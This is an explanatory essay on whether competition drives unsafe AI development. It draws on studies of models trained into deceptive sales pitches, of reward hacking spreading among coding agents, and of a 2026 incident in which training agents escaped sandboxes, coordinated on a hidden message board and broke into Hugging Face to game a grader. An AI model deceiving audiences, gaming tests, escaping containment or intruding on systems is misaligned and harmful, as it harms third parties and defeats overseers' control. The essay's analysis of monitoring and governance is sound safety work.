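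The gains seem real. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, the people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The rise in deception was less robust. With a second simulated audience, described by age and income instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%, but disinformation in elections did not rise on average.

El and Zou's experiment does not show that competition caused the result, although Liberman, on Language Log, treated it as an example of Alexander's traps with AI agents in place of people. The competitors in training were two drafts by the same model about the same product, and the model's instructions did not mention a rival. El and Zou also did not test training without competing drafts, such as training the model on scores that customers gave to each pitch by itself. A company with no competitors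 could run the same training to find out which of its own advertisements people liked best. The result may therefore show what happens when a model learns to please an audience, whether or not it has rivals.

Other experiments suggest that financial pressure can lead models to make harmful choices even without a rival. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), language models acted as investors who chose memes to post online. When told they had to reach a financial target to stay in the market, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average, even though each played alone. When models competed in tournaments, the more ethical ones finished higher overall.

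A competitive prompt can still change how models behave. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models debated one another with and without an instruction that stressed competition, and they exaggerated and were aggressive largely when they had the instruction. El and Zou's study lacks this kind of comparison. But the models had opponents either way, so the comparison tests the effect of telling models to compete, not the effect of having opponents.

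If two sellers in *Moloch's Bargain* trained their models equally well, each would again win half the customers, but with more deceptive pitches than before. One could still argue that this is a trap, but the even split follows from the rule that each simulated customer must choose one of the two texts. The sellers also lose nothing by deceiving people, so they would be no worse off than when they started. The harm would fall on the customers, like the smoke from the factory, unless regulators or wary buyers penalized the sellers.

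### Cheating that spreads by example

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents that work on the same team. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told them not to bypass the test and to report a task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

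The study covered 20,111 agents in 17 experiments, with about four fifths running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where work carried no labels, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

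The behaviour of Vaid's agents converges, as behaviour does on the lake, but here it converges because the agents learned how to pass the test and what the system would accept. They were not competing for a prize, and one agent's cheating took nothing away from another. An agent that reported the faulty test did not fall behind anyone.

Some results help separate these two influences. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told in one line that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that they took the label as permission. A single sentence had a similar effect on agents working alone, without a teammate's example. When Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated. The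 example did not have to come from someone else either, since 72 of 84 agents repeated a cheat that the record presented as their own earlier attempt.

Warnings also worked better than one would expect in a trap, where they don't change the incentives. Steve could have sent every owner on the lake two letters about the pollution, and a filter would have cost the same. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had no label. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings did much less once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

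The cheating was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so it isn't clear how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

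Imitation of this kind could turn into a trap if the agents had to compete for survival. Suppose a company runs a hundred agents and every week replaces the ten that score lowest on its tests with copies of the ten that score highest. Honest agents would disappear because others cheated, even if none of them ever imitated a cheater, much as careful laboratories disappear in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. The company could end this without anyone else's agreement by fixing its tests so that cheating no longer raises scores.

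## What did AI companies do under competitive pressure in 2026?

A company can fix a test that rewards cheating, but it may have tolerated the test because it was rushing to keep up with its rivals. In 2026 several leading AI companies had to explain why their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Many employees at these companies said that AI development might need to slow down and that no company could easily slow down alone.

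### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study the risks of AI often divide them into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to one person who could have acted differently, such as a criminal or a careless engineer. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds a third category, structural risks, which would stay about the same whatever any one person did. The paper compares them to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

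One example is an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

The company could have saved the victim on its own by leaving the brake on. But another team under the same pressure might have turned it off too, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe also see a structural cause. A single event can therefore belong to more than one category. Structural harms also include the job losses and monopolies that AI might bring about. These aren't competitive traps, because the companies that profit from them would have no reason to want them to stop.

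### The attack on Hugging Face

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training new research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, computers that OpenAI had tried to isolate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents discovered in May that they could use a shared system for installing software to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

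An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity broke the shared system, but the managers who handled the failure did not know about the message board. They closed one security hole and had the system rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages. Testing then resumed.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On July 8, agents that were stuck set up a new message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

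Over the next few days, without being told to, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

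OpenAI then invited outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program. Many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. In their written reasoning, they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

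METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out most of the training in May and June, and the company's own response was out of scope. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR reports that every important removal is noted in the text. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI took so long to notice.

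### An error, haste or a shared method?

Much of the evidence suggests that OpenAI made an error it could have corrected alone. It already had programs that read its models' reasoning and raised an alarm, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents also lacked many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public models. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

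OpenAI now requires monitoring for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The company took on this extra computing without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which suggests that, once informed, it gains by monitoring even if nobody else does. By the tests set out earlier, the lack of monitoring was an individual mistake.

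Ignorance may not be the whole explanation, however. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September report in The New York Times that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. If they did, the failure is closer to Merton's imperious immediacy of interest than to ignorance. That still doesn't show that competition was responsible, because even executives with no rivals can ignore warnings out of overconfidence. In the Uber case, investigators learned that the engineers had been worried about competitors' cars. Neither OpenAI's account nor METR's gives similar evidence about the decision not to monitor.

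Similar incidents at other companies suggest a problem with the methods they share. Anthropic reported four cases where its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Anthropic traced the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, which can encourage reward hacking. Amodei argued that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

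If developers all use the same method because nobody has found a safer one, they share a technical problem, and a company that solved it might gain by using the solution. They would be in a trap if, instead, a safer method were available but put any company that adopted it at a disadvantage. The cost of monitoring is such a disadvantage, but it did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from introducing new monitoring.

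More access would help investigators determine how much the training methods were to blame. The Decoder reported that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. To find out whether haste played a part, they would also need to know how managers decided what to monitor and what those managers expected their rivals to do in the meantime.

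### Five months of promises

After the attack, companies made several statements about slowing down. The table separates what they did or promised to do on their own from what they left to others.

| 2026 | Done or promised alone | Dependent on others | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: employees' statement | Nothing | An international effort with US support | Nothing yet |
| August: OpenAI's pause | Two weeks without some training, and its largest run on hold | Nothing | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
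| September: Anthropic's pause | Several weeks without some training | A common system for pacing | Little beyond Anthropic's own account |
| September: Amodei's first essay | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Common speed limits, and agreement with other governments | What the evaluators report |
| September 29: White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Possible laws later | What the auditors report, if the companies publish it |
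| November: Amodei's second essay | First steps towards his proposed rules | Legislation for all leading developers | What the evaluators report |

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had more than 1,100 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown or promise one.

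John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the statement to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge would help in a stag hunt. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

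On August 7, OpenAI delayed Astra, an upcoming model that might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models for such a reason. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued.

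Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and not that they delay for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that there was no guarantee they would do so, partly because of market pressure.

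Anthropic revealed its own pause in early September. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei argued that extra time had become valuable. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how this behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face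 attack, but more capable, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, and it called on governments to require that step of other companies. The step lets outsiders see more of what Anthropic does but does not limit how fast it develops AI. The second step needs government help, partly because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

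Other company leaders gave some support to caution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On September 29, Elon Musk of xAI, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as the official term for AI.

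The accord calls for four layers of control: a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee it all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. The four layers also do not limit the speed of development, so a company could comply with all of them while developing AI faster than before. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

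Such an accord can still help in a competitive trap, because a company that pays for audits is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals pay for them too. But this works only if each company can tell whether the others are paying. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new body in Washington, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting the following month and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents.

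By November, evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and provide for pacing more generally. Amodei welcomed a planned US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, but wanted to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. He still considered a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

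### Did the new releases break the promises?

While Trump and the companies' leaders were signing the accord, OpenAI was presenting products meant to let AI work more persistently and independently. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon nine days later.

None of these releases by itself contradicts the promises. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". The accord does not mention a slower pace, and the pauses were temporary. The November models may also have been well under way before the companies made their promises.

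Even so, Amodei wrote in his November essay that "now everything is happening faster". The companies could reply that progress would have been faster still without their precautions, but nobody outside them can check this because they had not named a speed they would stay below. A company can hardly break a promise to take enough time if it also decides how much is enough.

### Can a company stop alone?

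OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training for weeks, and investors do not seem to have lost interest. At the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. So a leading company can stop for a short time without driving investors away. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that no actor "is willing to stop unilaterally", which is more accurate than saying that none can.

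The pauses are weak evidence about a longer slowdown, though. Both companies were repairing their own defences, and another escape could have embarrassed them as they prepared to sell shares. That risk fell largely on the companies themselves, so each had good reason to deal with it alone. The July statement was about the shared risk that automated research will get out of control somewhere in the industry. A company that stopped for a year to reduce that risk would bear the whole loss of customers and staff itself, and a rival might cause the disaster anyway.

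Anthropic once had a policy of pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reported that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused alone. Yet in November Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

These seemingly contradictory positions are consistent in the worked example of two competing firms, where a firm benefits from holding back alone only if disaster is almost certain. A company that says "We cannot stop alone" may therefore mean that it would lose by stopping, given how large it believes the risk to be. Outsiders can examine its reasons for that belief, but they cannot easily check whether it would act differently if its estimate of the risk changed.

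The claim is least convincing for basic precautions. Without an international agreement, OpenAI could have run its existing monitors on a dangerous test and made sure that a warning in May reached the people handling a breakdown in July.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". In such a race, a company adopts a responsible practice and makes it an advantage in recruiting or winning customers, so its rivals copy it. He says the term does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

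He illustrates this with Anthropic's recruiting. When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This kind of hiring pressure would change the payoffs in a trap. If a varnish company that tested every batch attracted the best chemists, testing might pay for itself even if buyers could not tell tested varnish from untested.

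The evidence for this is mainly Amodei's own account of his company's success. The events of August and September partly fit it, since Anthropic announced a pause two weeks after OpenAI did, and both asked METR to investigate. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. But each had also just had its own incidents, which would have given it a reason to pause even without a rival.

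A race to the top is also more likely for some practices than for others. Job candidates can ask whether a company admits outside evaluators, and admitting them may not slow the company much. A race to the top is less likely for slower development, which gives customers a reason to switch to a more capable model. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and thinks the race to the top can only counteract it.

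He acknowledges another difficulty with his strategy. A company has more influence over the others if it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field", partly because followers learn from leaders. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. The paper concludes that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

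Suppose a leader is 10 steps ahead and moves 10 steps a year. A follower also moves 10 steps a year, 4 from its own research and 6 from copying. If the leader slows to 5 steps a year and the follower keeps its speed, the follower catches up in two years. But if the follower can then copy only half as much, it moves 7 steps a year and needs five years to catch up. These numbers are invented, and no one knows how much real followers' progress depends on copying. The more it depends on copying, the less of its lead a leader would lose by slowing down.

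### The critics' case

Amodei notes that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. The second accusation has a plausible argument behind it. If evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. A rule that slows every company equally also helps the leader stay ahead.

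A rule can benefit the companies that ask for it and still make the public safer. Exempting small developers would also remove much of the first problem. Anthropic deserves credit for asking for rules that would bind it too, since a company that was only using its rivals as an excuse would have no reason to want the trap to end. But a company risks little by asking for a law that seems unlikely to pass, and in September the president was telling AI companies to police themselves.

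Critics can also say that the companies exaggerate how little freedom they have. Blaming competition leaves the remedy to governments and lets the companies carry on in the meantime. Adler told Nolan that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. The missing monitors at OpenAI are good evidence for this view.

### Showing where the computing power goes

Critics and supporters of the companies would both learn more from seeing how the companies use their computing power. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would then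 cap the share that goes to making AI more capable.

They illustrate the idea with an imaginary company:

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into these categories. Any research that makes AI more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also makes AI safer. The fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capped category. The company would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

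A random sample makes large-scale cheating risky. If 10% of the computing power in the supposedly harmless projects is really used to make AI more capable, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions comes from a disguised project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the hidden share is 2%, the chance is about 45% in each report. The auditor still has to recognise the disguised project from its description, and the sample doesn't cover computing power that never enters the log.

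Auditors would therefore also have to look for unreported chips and work that the company had moved to someone else's computers. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% for capability research might really be using 21%, still far below the 66% in their example.

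The proposal limits research as well as large training runs because research would continue even if the runs were delayed. Lifland warns that if companies only delayed their runs, they would accumulate better methods without using them. Progress could then jump when the runs resumed, or someone could steal the methods in the meantime.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use the year to set up something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

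Disclosure lets each company see whether its rivals are holding back. In a stag hunt, where each company would slow down if it knew the others would too, that may be enough. Frequent reports also shorten the time in which a company could race in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing at some levels of risk depends on that time being short. But in a prisoner's dilemma, disclosure alone would not change a company's choice. A mandatory cap with penalties could, at least for the companies under that government's authority.

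Moving computing power to customers also reduces the financial cost of restraint. The company in the example has almost three times as much to sell, so it can earn more now while giving up some progress later. If every company did this at once, prices would probably fall and each would gain less.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Taking the computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, and the best tested rule that also cuts capability research does at most one percentage point better. This suggests that more safety research might reduce the risk considerably without slowing progress. But the model has one company and a regulator, so no rivals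 can win over customers who lose service. A company with competitors would find it hard to take computing power from its customers if its rivals didn't do the same, whereas Larsen and Dean's plan would give customers more.

A company could start publishing audited figures before any of its rivals did. This would reveal something about its plans, and might embarrass it if the figures showed that little went to safety. But the company would not have to slow down to publish them, so it could not justify refusing by saying that no company can slow down alone.
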